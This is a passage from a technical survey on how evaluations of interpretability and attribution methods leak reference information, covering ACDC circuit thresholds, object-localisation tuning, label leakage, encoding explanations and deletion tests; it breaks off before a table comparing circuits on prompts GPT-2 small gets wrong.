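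Conmy and colleagues illustrated ACDC with one circuit per task, using thresholds of 0.0575 for IOI, 0.095 for Python documentation strings and 0.01585 for date completion (Greater-Than). The last threshold is on a different scale because that run measured the change in the probability of a correct year rather than the shift in the whole output distribution. In describing the runs, they give no rule for choosing the thresholds, so it is unclear whether the reference circuits influenced the choice.

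The documentation-string task shows how much this choice matters. The model has 1,377 edges, and the table gives results for several circuits. The logit gap is the average difference between the model's raw scores for the correct variable name and wrong ones.

| Circuit | Edges | Divergence from the full model | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
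| ACDC optimising the logit gap, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Human circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

Conmy and colleagues describe the 34-edge circuit as a close match to the human one. Even if the 258-edge circuit contained all 37 reference edges, its F1 would be only 0.25, whereas a 34-edge circuit can reach 0.96. But the 258-edge circuit matches the full model's behaviour much more closely, and the 34-edge circuit on average scores a wrong variable name higher than the right one. A user might still choose the high threshold to get a small, readable circuit, but not to get a faithful one. Tuning ACDC on this reference would therefore select a circuit that shares the human circuit's edges and, like the human circuit, fails at the task.

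IOI has a similar trade-off. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the human circuit. At 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and found some of the heads that work against the correct name, none of which it had found at the higher threshold. It also found several heads that the human analysis hadn't reported. Those extra heads would count as errors, so someone tuning for precision would avoid the lower threshold even if some of those heads do contribute to the task.

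### What a high AUROC leaves open

AUROC uses the whole ranking, so it doesn't require a cutoff, but the quality of the circuit still depends on one. In the 100-edge example, there are 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a true and a false edge, and the method ranks the true edge higher in 870 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.967. The same ranking has an F1 of 0.78 at the best cutoff and 0.51 when the cutoff keeps 25 edges.

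A good ranking is even less of a guarantee of a good circuit when true edges are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all edges is true, and a cutoff has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on $\pi$, so the same curve can correspond to very different circuits. A point with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 looks good on any ROC plot. In the 100-edge example, where 10% of the edges are true, its precision would be 64%. Conmy and colleagues' version of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, of which 1,041 belong to their IOI reference and 262 to their Greater-Than reference. At the same point, precision would be 34% for IOI and 11% for Greater-Than, where about eight of every nine proposed edges would be wrong.

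AUROC also gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including many that no user would accept. Half of the horizontal axis covers rates above 0.5, where a proposed IOI circuit would contain at least 15,900 false edges. Two methods can differ in AUROC because of how they order edges in this range, even if their first thousand edges are equally good.

A precision–recall curve reflects how rare true edges are, because precision falls as false edges accumulate. Average precision, a common summary of the curve, is the mean of the precision at the rank of each true edge, and it is 0.85 in the 100-edge example. If the network had ten times as many false edges, spread through the ranking in the same proportions, 10 false edges would precede the seventh true edge instead of 1, and 200 would precede the tenth instead of 20. The AUROC would still be 0.967, but average precision would drop to 0.68.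 But average precision for a random ranking is roughly $\pi$, so values from models with different shares of true edges aren't directly comparable. The user also still has to choose the cutoff.

### The ACDC protocol

Conmy and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of evaluation in 2023. Their references were the circuits that humans had identified for IOI, Greater-Than and documentation strings, and the compiled circuits of two Tracr models. They compared ACDC with two older methods that they had adapted. Subnetwork probing (SP) trains a mask over the network's components with a penalty on the number of components kept. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the top $k$.

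For each method, they swept the setting that controls circuit size: the threshold $\tau$ for ACDC, the penalty strength $\lambda$ for SP and the number $k$ for HISP. Each run produced a circuit, whose recall and false-positive rate define a point. They kept only the Pareto frontier, the points that no other point beats on one measure without losing on the other. They joined these points with "pessimistic segments", in which recall stays at the level of one point until the false-positive rate reaches that of the next.

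Choosing the frontier points requires the reference circuit. HISP's circuits are nested, so a larger $k$ can only add edges, whether true or false. ACDC and SP start afresh at each setting, so a run that keeps more false edges can also find fewer true ones. For example, suppose three thresholds give false-positive rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, with recalls of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.70. The frontier omits the middle run because the first beats it on both measures. A user who chose the middle threshold would get that inferior circuit and, without a reference, could not tell that it was inferior. Conmy and colleagues plotted the omitted runs as separate points, but the AUROC leaves them out.

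The pessimistic segments instead lower the AUROC, sometimes by a lot. The abstract of the ACDC paper reports a Greater-Than circuit of 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Measured against the 262-edge reference, the circuit has perfect precision and 26% recall. It came from a run that optimised the task's own measure, the probability of a correct year, and under that objective ACDC's AUROC on Greater-Than was only 0.461. A curve through this one point would have an area of 0.63 with straight lines, but only 0.26 with pessimistic segments. A method with an AUROC below 0.5 under this protocol is therefore not necessarily worse than chance. Since one rule raises the result and the other lowers it, readers can't work out the net effect from a published AUROC.

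ACDC's results also depended heavily on its objective, at least on IOI and Greater-Than. The table gives each method's edge-level AUROC on the three language tasks, both when it matches the model's full output distribution and when it optimises the task's own score.

| Task | Objective | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Full output | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Task score | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
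| Greater-Than | Full output | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Task score | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Documentation strings | Full output | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Documentation strings | Task score | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

On IOI, switching the objective reverses the order of the three methods. A researcher who tried both objectives and reported the higher AUROC for each task would be tuning on the reference, even though AUROC involves no cutoff. Conmy and colleagues published both sets of results and recommended matching the full output on all language tasks. They based that advice partly on how well this objective recovered known circuits, but a single recommendation for several tasks leaks far less information about the references than a separate choice for each. ACDC stayed ahead on all three tasks when they scored nodes instead of edges, so its lead under this objective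 doesn't come from scoring edges when SP and HISP select nodes.

Conmy and colleagues wrote that the circuits found by humans probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones, and that their ground truth is "not 100% reliable". Some of the edges were also a matter of convention. The human analysis of IOI describes links between groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group to every member of the next. For Greater-Than, including all the earlier connections into certain heads would have made up more than half of the circuit, so as a compromise they added only those from early MLPs. Geng and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 963 edges instead of 1,041. Tuning a cutoff on one version therefore fits it to that version's conventions as well as to whatever the version gets right about the model.

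### Later uses of the curve

InterpBench replaced the human references with circuits that training had built into the models. Gupta and colleagues used edge-level AUROC on 16 of its models to compare ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of SP, one that masks nodes and one that masks edges. They swept ACDC's threshold and SP's penalty strength. ACDC clearly beat node-level SP, with a p-value of about 0.0004. The effect size was 0.742, meaning a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC would exceed one from node-level SP about 74% of the time. The two methods had looked much more alike on the human references.

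Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, and conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison on 16 models can easily miss a moderate difference. Their test also treats the two sets of scores as independent, although both methods ran on the same models. A paired test would account for some models being harder than others, and might have detected a smaller difference.

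Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained each model until it passed every intervention test. They suggest the small gradients could explain the weak results of SP and plain EAP, but EAP-IG, which also uses gradients, did well. The reference circuits here are much more trustworthy than the human ones, so the result is good evidence about how the methods rank edges on small models with one task each.

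*IBCircuit* still uses the 2023 protocol. It adds noise to a model's components, trains a weight that controls how much noise each one receives, and keeps the components that receive the least. For the comparison with human circuits, it scores nodes instead of edges and keeps from 10% to 100% of them in steps of 10 percentage points. As in the ACDC paper, the curve joins the points on the Pareto frontier with pessimistic segments. IBCircuit did better than ACDC, SP and attribution patching (the node-level relative of EAP) on IOI, but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

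Using only ten cutoffs lowers the AUROC only slightly for IOI. A perfect ranking of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would include about 14 of the 26 reference heads at the first cutoff and all of them at the second, for an AUROC of about 0.99. The change *IBCircuit* makes to ACDC matters more. It scores each node by the effect of removing it and then keeps a fixed share of nodes, whereas the original ACDC uses a threshold to determine what to keep. The comparison is therefore between rankings, one of which comes from a modified ACDC, and it provides little evidence about the circuits that users of either method would get with their own settings.

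### Box labels in object localisation

Image researchers have measured much more directly what tuning on the reference can do. In weakly supervised object localisation, they train a classifier on labels such as "duck", with no information about where the duck is, and then use it to draw a box around the object. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), scores each region of the image by how strongly it supports the class. Researchers keep the regions above a cutoff, often 20% of the highest score, and draw the tightest box around the largest connected patch. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

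This closely resembles feature attribution, except that the reference there is a box marking where the duck is, and a classifier may have recognised the duck partly by the water. A score map that accurately showed the classifier's reliance on the water would lose points. Comparing tuned and untuned scores is still informative, because both use the same reference.

The task's rules allow only class labels, but researchers had been tuning their methods with boxes. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that earlier papers had chosen a cutoff by "observing a few qualitative results", searched over a grid of values, or compared settings on the test images. Between 2016 and 2019, the best reported accuracy had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, a large collection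 of everyday images.

Choe and colleagues argue that some tuning of this kind is unavoidable, because class labels don't determine where an object ends. Suppose the classifier scores each patch by the probability that an image containing it shows a duck. If water appears in duck photographs more reliably than feet do, then

$$p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet}) < p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water}),$$

and any cutoff low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Even a perfect estimate of these probabilities wouldn't help. The remedy they chose was to give every method the same small amount of box information.

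Choe and colleagues divided each data set into training images with only class labels, a small separate set with boxes or outlines, and test images. The separate set had ten images per class for ImageNet and about five for CUB. For each method, they trained models with 30 random combinations of settings and kept the combination that did best on the separate set. They drew the settings from the full range of possible values so that nobody's experience could narrow the search. For the final score, they used the cutoff that worked best on the test images, or average precision where they had exact outlines.

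They also included two baselines. One, which they call few-shot learning, used the separate set to train a network that predicts the object's location. The other put a round blob in the middle of every image. The table gives averages over three data sets and three network architectures for CAM and five later methods. The last column comes from the journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020).

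| Method | Conference version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| CutMix | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| ADL | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| ACoL | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| SPG | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Few-shot baseline | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Blob in the centre | 52.3 | 50.5 |

Under equal conditions, three years of apparent progress came to at most 0.2 points. The few-shot baseline beat the best method by almost 12 points, so the box labels were more useful for training than for tuning. The baseline needed only one or two labelled images per class to overtake CAM on CUB and the third data set, OpenImages, but eight to ten on ImageNet.

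Leaked boxes account for only some of the lost progress. Choe and colleagues also point to differences in training, and the older accuracy figures required the right class as well as the right box. Part of the earlier gain came from a weak baseline. When Choe and colleagues retrained CAM on ImageNet with one common architecture and used the best cutoff, its accuracy on the older measure rose from the published 46.3% to 51.8%, above the 48.7% reported for the best later method.

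Comparisons at a fixed cutoff had also been misleading. Several later methods hide parts of the image during training so that the classifier has to use more of the object. This spreads out the scores, so at a fixed cutoff of 20% the boxes are larger and often look better. When each method was given its best cutoff, most of the advantage disappeared. Using the reference to set every method's cutoff made the comparison fairer, but it also raised each score above what a user could expect.

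The journal version corrected a further selection effect. In the conference version, Choe and colleagues had saved each model at several stages of training and used the stage with the best localisation on the separate set. They later decided this was a mistake, because accuracy fluctuates early in training and the peak can be noise. When they used the final stage and revised measures, all five later methods scored below CAM on average. Because the measures also changed, the difference between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of picking the best stage.

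Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, objected that even the separate set gives the methods boxes that a user wouldn't have. They repeated the evaluation with different sources of information for choosing the model and the cutoff. The percentages of correct boxes for CAM were as follows.

| Model chosen with | Cutoff chosen with | CUB | ImageNet |
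|---|---|---|---|
| True boxes, validation images | True boxes, test images | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| True boxes, validation images | True boxes, validation images | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Class labels, validation images | True boxes, test images | 29.4 | 46.8 |
| Generated boxes, validation images | Generated boxes, validation images | 68.0 | 63.9 |

Choosing the cutoff on the validation images instead of the test images lowered CAM's score by only 1.2 points on CUB and 0.2 on ImageNet. Two other methods lost about 3 points on CUB. Choosing the model without boxes lowered CAM's score by 41 points on CUB and 17 on ImageNet, even though the cutoff was still chosen using the test boxes. With the model chosen this way, CAM scored worse on both datasets than Choe and colleagues' blob in the centre of the image, which scored 59.7 on CUB and 52.5 on ImageNet.

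The loss is so large because localisation and classification improve at different times. On CUB, localisation peaked within the first few rounds of training and then declined, while classification accuracy kept rising. Selecting by class labels therefore favours a late model that draws poor boxes, and the true boxes helped mainly by showing when to stop training. Methods that train a mask to find a circuit also have a training length and a penalty strength to set, and tuning those against the true circuit could leak much more information than tuning the final cutoff does.

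Generated boxes recovered almost all of the loss. Murtaza and colleagues made the boxes in the table with CLIP, a publicly available model trained on images and their captions. A user could do the same, so these boxes aren't oracle information. But accuracy on CUB fell to 22.8% when boxes from a simpler method, which groups similar neighbouring pixels, also set the cutoff.

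## Showing the true label to an attribution method

Many attribution methods explain one class at a time. Given a photograph of a bird, they can score every pixel for "duck" or for "goose", with different results. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls a method class-dependent if its scores $e(x,c)$ for an input $x$ change with the class $c$, and class-independent if it produces a single set of scores $e(x)$. Popular methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are class-dependent, so someone has to choose the class. A user with a new, unlabeled input can choose the predicted class, but a benchmark that supplies the true label instead leaks part of the answer. Both proofs and experiments demonstrate this leak.

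### Two clues that cancel out

Suppose two classes are equally common and an input contains two clues that are independent given the class. Clue A favours class 1 by 4 to 1, and clue B favours class 0 by 4 to 1. The odds of class 1 are then $1 \times 4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$, so its probability given the full input is 0.5.

Suppose a benchmark limits each explanation to one clue and scores it by how well a second model, the evaluator, can predict the true label from that clue. A method that receives the true label keeps clue A when the label is 1 and clue B when it is 0. In both cases, the evaluator has odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the correct class, so it gives that class a probability of 0.8. The evaluator never receives the label, but the choice of clue depends on it, so the chosen clue predicts the label better than both clues together.

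This advantage remains when we average over all inputs. Suppose each clue points to the right class 80% of the time. Then both are right for 64% of inputs, both are wrong for 4%, and they conflict for 32%. The table gives the evaluator's log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true label), averaged over all inputs. Higher is better.

| What the evaluator gets | Average log-likelihood | Accuracy |
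|---|---|---|
| Both clues | −0.374 | 80% |
| One clue, chosen without the label | −0.500 | 80% |
| One clue, chosen with the true label | −0.279 | 96% |

The oracle gap, the difference between the last two rows, is 0.222, and all of it comes from inputs that the model gets wrong. When the model is right, the true and predicted labels are the same, so a class-dependent method returns the same scores for both. The leak can therefore have only a small effect on an easy task, where the model makes few errors, but a much larger one on a hard task.

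### Three lemmas about labels

Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 states that this can happen in general. Let $F$ be the true distribution of inputs and labels, and let $x_{\text{top}_n}$ be the $n$% of features with the highest scores. Then there are class-dependent methods and distributions for which, at some $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big].$$

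The lemma proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The proof uses an example with two features. The first, $x_1$, is uniform between 0 and 1, the second is always ½, and the probability of class 1 is their average. If $x_1$ is 0.1 and the label is 1, the full input gives the label a probability of 0.3. A method with access to the label can raise this to 0.5 by hiding $x_1$, the only informative feature, and keeping the constant.

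Replacing the true label with the model's prediction removes the oracle information. The prediction is a function of the input, so a method that explains the predicted class counts as class-independent. By Lemma 2, no class-independent method can beat the full input on average. This is because information about the label reaches the explanation only through the input, and processing the input can lose some of that information but can't add any.

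Individual explanations can still mislead (Lemma 3). In the example, a model that breaks ties in favour of class 1 would predict class 1 when the clues conflict. A method that explains this prediction keeps clue A, which makes the probability of class 1 appear to be 0.8 when the full input supports only 0.5. The model is wrong in half of these cases, so the average score does not improve, but a person reading any one explanation would be overconfident. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation drops the word "denies", a 55% chance of readmission may look like 80%.

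### A remedy and three medical data sets

The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose is to reward a set of features for reproducing the model's whole distribution over classes, including its uncertainty. They call such methods distribution-aware. Their method SHAP-KL gives a set of features $s$ the value

$$v_x(s) = -D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_s)\big),$$

and then computes Shapley values, which average how much a feature adds over all the sets it could join. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce these values in one step.

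For the two conflicting clues, ordinary Shapley values for class 1 are +0.3 for clue A and −0.3 for clue B, and the signs swap for class 0. SHAP-KL gives both clues zero, because adding clue A first moves the prediction away from the correct 0.5, adding it after clue B moves the prediction back, and the two effects cancel. The label therefore can't be used to pick the clue that supports it. But the user also can't tell from two zeros that the input contains strong evidence in both directions.

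Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on models that detected a fault in electrical conduction from heart recordings, graded diabetic eye damage from retinal photographs, and predicted readmission within 30 days from hospital discharge summaries. They scored each method with an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, so that it couldn't adapt to any particular method. They kept a growing share of the method's top-scored features and averaged the evaluator's log-likelihood over all shares.

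On all three data sets, many class-dependent methods that received the true label did better with some of the features than with all of them. An imperfect evaluator could also cause this, for instance by handling small sets of features better than large ones. The distribution-aware methods offer a check because, by Lemma 2, they cannot do better than the full input if the evaluator is perfect. FastSHAP-KL did slightly better than the full input on the retinal photographs, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries. The class-dependent methods exceeded it by more, so Jethani and colleagues concluded that leakage was the main cause.

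That argument is reasonable but indirect, since the evaluator's error may differ between selections. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) later cited the retinal experiment as a case where a misestimated evaluator made small explanations outperform the full input. The retinal result is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than the other two.

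Jethani and colleagues also ran the class-dependent methods with the predicted class. The table compares two pairs of methods that differ mainly in whether they score features for one class or for the whole distribution.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S, predicted class | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
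| FastSHAP, predicted class | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

The distribution-aware version was clearly better in both pairs on the heart recordings, and in the FastSHAP pair on the retinal photographs. In the other three comparisons the confidence intervals overlapped, and on the discharge summaries the class-dependent versions were slightly better. So there is a strong case for withholding the true label, but a much weaker case for abandoning class-dependent methods once a benchmark withholds it.

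### Explainers that send a code

A method can also get an inflated score without receiving any label. L2X and INVASE jointly train a selector network, which picks features, and a predictor network, which predicts from them. Because the selector has the whole input, it can infer the class and encode it in its choice of features, and the predictor can learn to decode it. Choosing one pixel from a 784-pixel image can convey up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten digits.

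*Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that, with noise-free labels and no more classes than features, the training objective of such methods favours keeping at most one feature. It also reports that L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The explanation gets credit for information in the choice of pixel, not in the pixel itself. This distorts the score in a similar way to oracle information, although it isn't oracle information in the strict sense, because the selector works from the input alone and a user could run the same procedure.

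The paper's test, EVAL-X, replaces the predictor with an evaluator trained on random subsets of features, so it can't learn the code. L2X's accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to chance, and INVASE's fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. On detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, also close to chance. The paper's own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random subsets from the start, and its accuracy on the digits fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

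A subtler code arises when one feature determines which other features matter. Puli and colleagues use an example with three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c=1$, the label matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c=0$, it matches $b$ with probability 0.9. Suppose an explanation shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, but never shows $c$. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ should expect the label to match it with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, but someone who also infers that $c=1$ because the explanation shows $a$ can expect a match with probability 0.9.

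Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if its selection carries such extra information about the label:

$$q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v),$$

where $x_v$ are the values shown and $E_v = 1$ means that the explanation selected exactly those features. They then asked which tests penalise encoding. ROAR, a benchmark that deletes the selected features and retrains a model on the rest, gives the coin-flip explanation a perfect score, because what remains says nothing about the label. EVAL-X gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode, but it can still prefer an encoding explanation to a poor honest one. It gives the coin-flip explanation −0.44, while an honest explanation that always shows $c$ gets −0.69.

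Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty proportional to the extra information in the selection. With their penalty weight of 20, the coin-flip explanation's score drops to about −2.5. They also tested images that had two pictures, one above the other, each of a cat or a dog, and a colour patch that determined which picture set the label. An explanation that showed the picture that set the label but hid the colour patch scored −0.41 on EVAL-X. This beat the −0.61 of an explanation that always showed the lower picture, so that its selection carried no extra information. STRIPE-X reversed the order, lowering the first explanation's score to −0.87 and leaving the second at −0.61.

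REAL-X also has this problem. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch per image, it left the colour out of its selection in every case. *Hide&amp;Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tested REAL-X on synthetic data in which the sign of one feature, the switch, determines which others matter. REAL-X identified the switch every time, while INVASE found it in about 51% of inputs and L2X in about 58%. The two results are compatible because Ellinson and colleagues let REAL-X choose how many features to keep. If it can keep only one, the switch is useless by itself, so REAL-X's objective favours leaving it out. *Hide&amp;Seek*'s description of REAL-X as free of leakage therefore holds only when the method can keep enough features.

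INVASE found the switch about half the time because it replaces hidden features with zero, so the predictor can learn to treat a zero as, for example, a negative switch. The selector then needs to show the switch only when it is positive, which happens in half of the inputs. Correcting these omissions by hand raised the share of relevant features INVASE found from 83–90% to at least 99.8%. L2X often missed the switch even though the benchmark let it select the largest true number of features.

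To prevent leakage, Ellinson and colleagues fill hidden features with random draws from the data, so that no special value marks them as hidden. Their proof that this works assumes the draws are conditioned on the features still visible, but their method draws each feature independently. The method still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time, even with correlations of 0.9 between features.

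Language models produce encoding explanations too. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the day and one for the film. Some reviews were followed by an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to predict the sentiment and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 threshold for encoding in this test.

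Explanations designed to encode the class label can also pass EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes choosing words from film reviews by how strongly they correlate with the class to be conveyed. With ten words per review, EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%, high enough to pass the paper's test for encoding. Because the chosen words are evidence for the class, training the evaluator on random subsets doesn't help it detect the encoding.

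### What the shape of a deleted region reveals

Deletion tests remove the pixels that a method scored highest and measure how much accuracy falls. Removing pixels creates images unlike any the classifier was trained on, so ROAR retrains the classifier on the altered images. But the retrained classifier can then learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the test deletes it, but the retrained classifier can still infer the answer from where the pixels are missing.

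Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and $x'$ the image after the gap has a filling. With $I$ for mutual information,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The other two terms give the mask's net contribution. If a fixed colour replaces the removed pixels, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets $I(M;C)$.

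To see how large this term is, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on full images.

The leak can raise or lower a method's score, depending on the order in which the test deletes pixels. If the most important pixels go first, a good method should make accuracy fall, so a mask that reveals the label lowers the score. If the least important go first, high accuracy counts in the method's favour, so the same information raises the score. One variant of integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image, came last of four under the first order and top under the second.

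Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to recover. It also skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%. The table shows how well the rankings from the two deletion orders agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Data set | Retraining | Fixed filling | Neighbour filling |
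|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Food-101 | Yes | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Food-101 | No | 0.32 | −0.03 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large. On Food-101, a collection of higher-resolution food photographs, agreement between the two orders improved with retraining but disappeared without retraining, which is how ROAD works. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' results were very close on this data set, so small differences could change the ranking. Even so, the CIFAR-10 result may not carry over to other images. Agreement is also only indirect evidence of accuracy, since both orders could favour the same wrong method.

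Later work supports the claim that masks leak class information more than it supports ROAD as a remedy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that evaluation metrics including ROAD still give inconsistent results across models, data sets and stages of training. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that standard deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the removed region, and adds ROAD as a check alongside measures that don't use deletion. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by choosing masks independently of the image and its class, which makes $I(M;C)$ zero.

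### When the label is part of the question

A user can legitimately ask a method about a class they have chosen. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a chemist has a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing, and wants to know which parts of a molecule make that outcome more likely. The chemist asks about the same class for every molecule, so the choice of class reveals nothing about any particular molecule. Similarly, a developer who knows that a model mistook a duck for a goose can ask which pixels counted for "duck". For the two clues, +0.3 and −0.3 are correct answers to the question of what favours class 1.

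On this view the class belongs to the thing being explained. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the explained function of a multi-class model as $f_c$, the model's score for a target class $c$. That is sound mathematics, but it leaves open where $c$ came from, and a benchmark has to say. (The correct answer in a circuit metric, such as "Mary" over "John", raises the same issue.)

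The true label corrupts the score when the method receives each input's true label as the class to explain, and the score measures how well an evaluator can predict that label from the selected features. Even a control explanation built from the label alone could then score well. In the duck example, the developer can use the map for "duck" to investigate the mistake, but the evaluator's success at recovering "duck" from the map isn't evidence that the method explains new images well. A fairer test would remove individual regions, including those that count against "duck", and check whether the model's score for "duck" changes by as much as the map implies.

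Benchmarks that compare attributions with planted features or drawn boxes also need care over which label the attribution method receives, even though no evaluator predicts a label. If the classifier mistakes a duck for a goose, the map for "duck" might cover the bird while the map for "goose" covers the grass beside it. A user with an unlabelled photograph would get the "goose" map. Scoring the "duck" map is appropriate if the benchmark tests where the model finds evidence for a named object, but it overstates how well the method would explain the model's own predictions.

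## Giving the method the task answers, the locations or the test intervention

Many benchmarks on language models give the method the correct answer to each prompt or the locations in the network to examine, or test its circuit with the same ablation it used to find the circuit. Supplying the answers is usually a legitimate part of the task. Supplying locations is a leak when they come from an earlier analysis of the same network. Reusing the ablation is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to test which components suffice under that ablation, but it is a leak if readers take the score as a general measure of quality. Most of the evidence is indirect because few experiments change one of these inputs and nothing else.

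### Correct answers as an objective

To find a circuit for the apple sentence, EAP can use the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", $m$, as its objective. It estimates the effect of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the prompt, $a'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $a_v$ is the input of $v$. An edge gets a high score if giving it the counterfactual value would hurt "Mary" relative to "John". *MIB* then uses the logit difference again to calculate the faithfulness of the finished circuit.

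Using the same number to find circuits and to score them favours methods that optimise it, even though the task answers don't reveal the circuit. One of the benchmark's measures, CPR, averages faithfulness over many circuit sizes, and higher is better. Circuits that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 1.85, and exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect by replacing its value, scored 2.30. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which trains a mask to reproduce the model's full output distribution and doesn't use the answers, scored 0.97.

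UGS scores worse on this measure because it imitates the model closely. On the benchmark's other measure, CMD, UGS and EAP-IG tie at 0.03. CMD is the distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Part of the contrast arises because *MIB* builds the circuits differently for each measure. For CPR it keeps the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD it keeps those with the largest effects in either direction. A high CPR is useful to someone who wants the parts that favour "Mary", but it doesn't mean the circuit describes the model well.

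A method can avoid using the task answers by matching the full output distribution, as UGS does. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rounding sometimes turns tiny probabilities into zeros, which makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions infinite. Its main results therefore use differences in logits or probabilities between correct and incorrect answers, though its experiments with the divergence led to qualitatively similar conclusions. The choice of objective mattered much more in Conmy and colleagues' experiments, where changing it reversed the ranking of three methods on IOI.

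### Dropping the prompts that the model gets wrong

Benchmarks also use the answers to select prompts. In one of its two tracks, *MIB* drops every example where the model gets the original prompt or a counterfactual one wrong. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, gets 65% of the addition prompts right, so the filter removes at least a third of them. The filter gives the method no information about the circuit, and a user with labelled prompts could apply it too. But the resulting score covers only examples the model answers correctly.

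Zhang and colleagues' separate scores for prompts the model got right and wrong indicate how much this can hide. A circuit agrees with the model on a wrong prompt if it gives the same wrong answer. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 IOI test prompts wrong, and they scored the circuits on all 884 and on a sample of 10,000 that it got right. The table compares three automatic methods with the human circuit, all under mean ablation.

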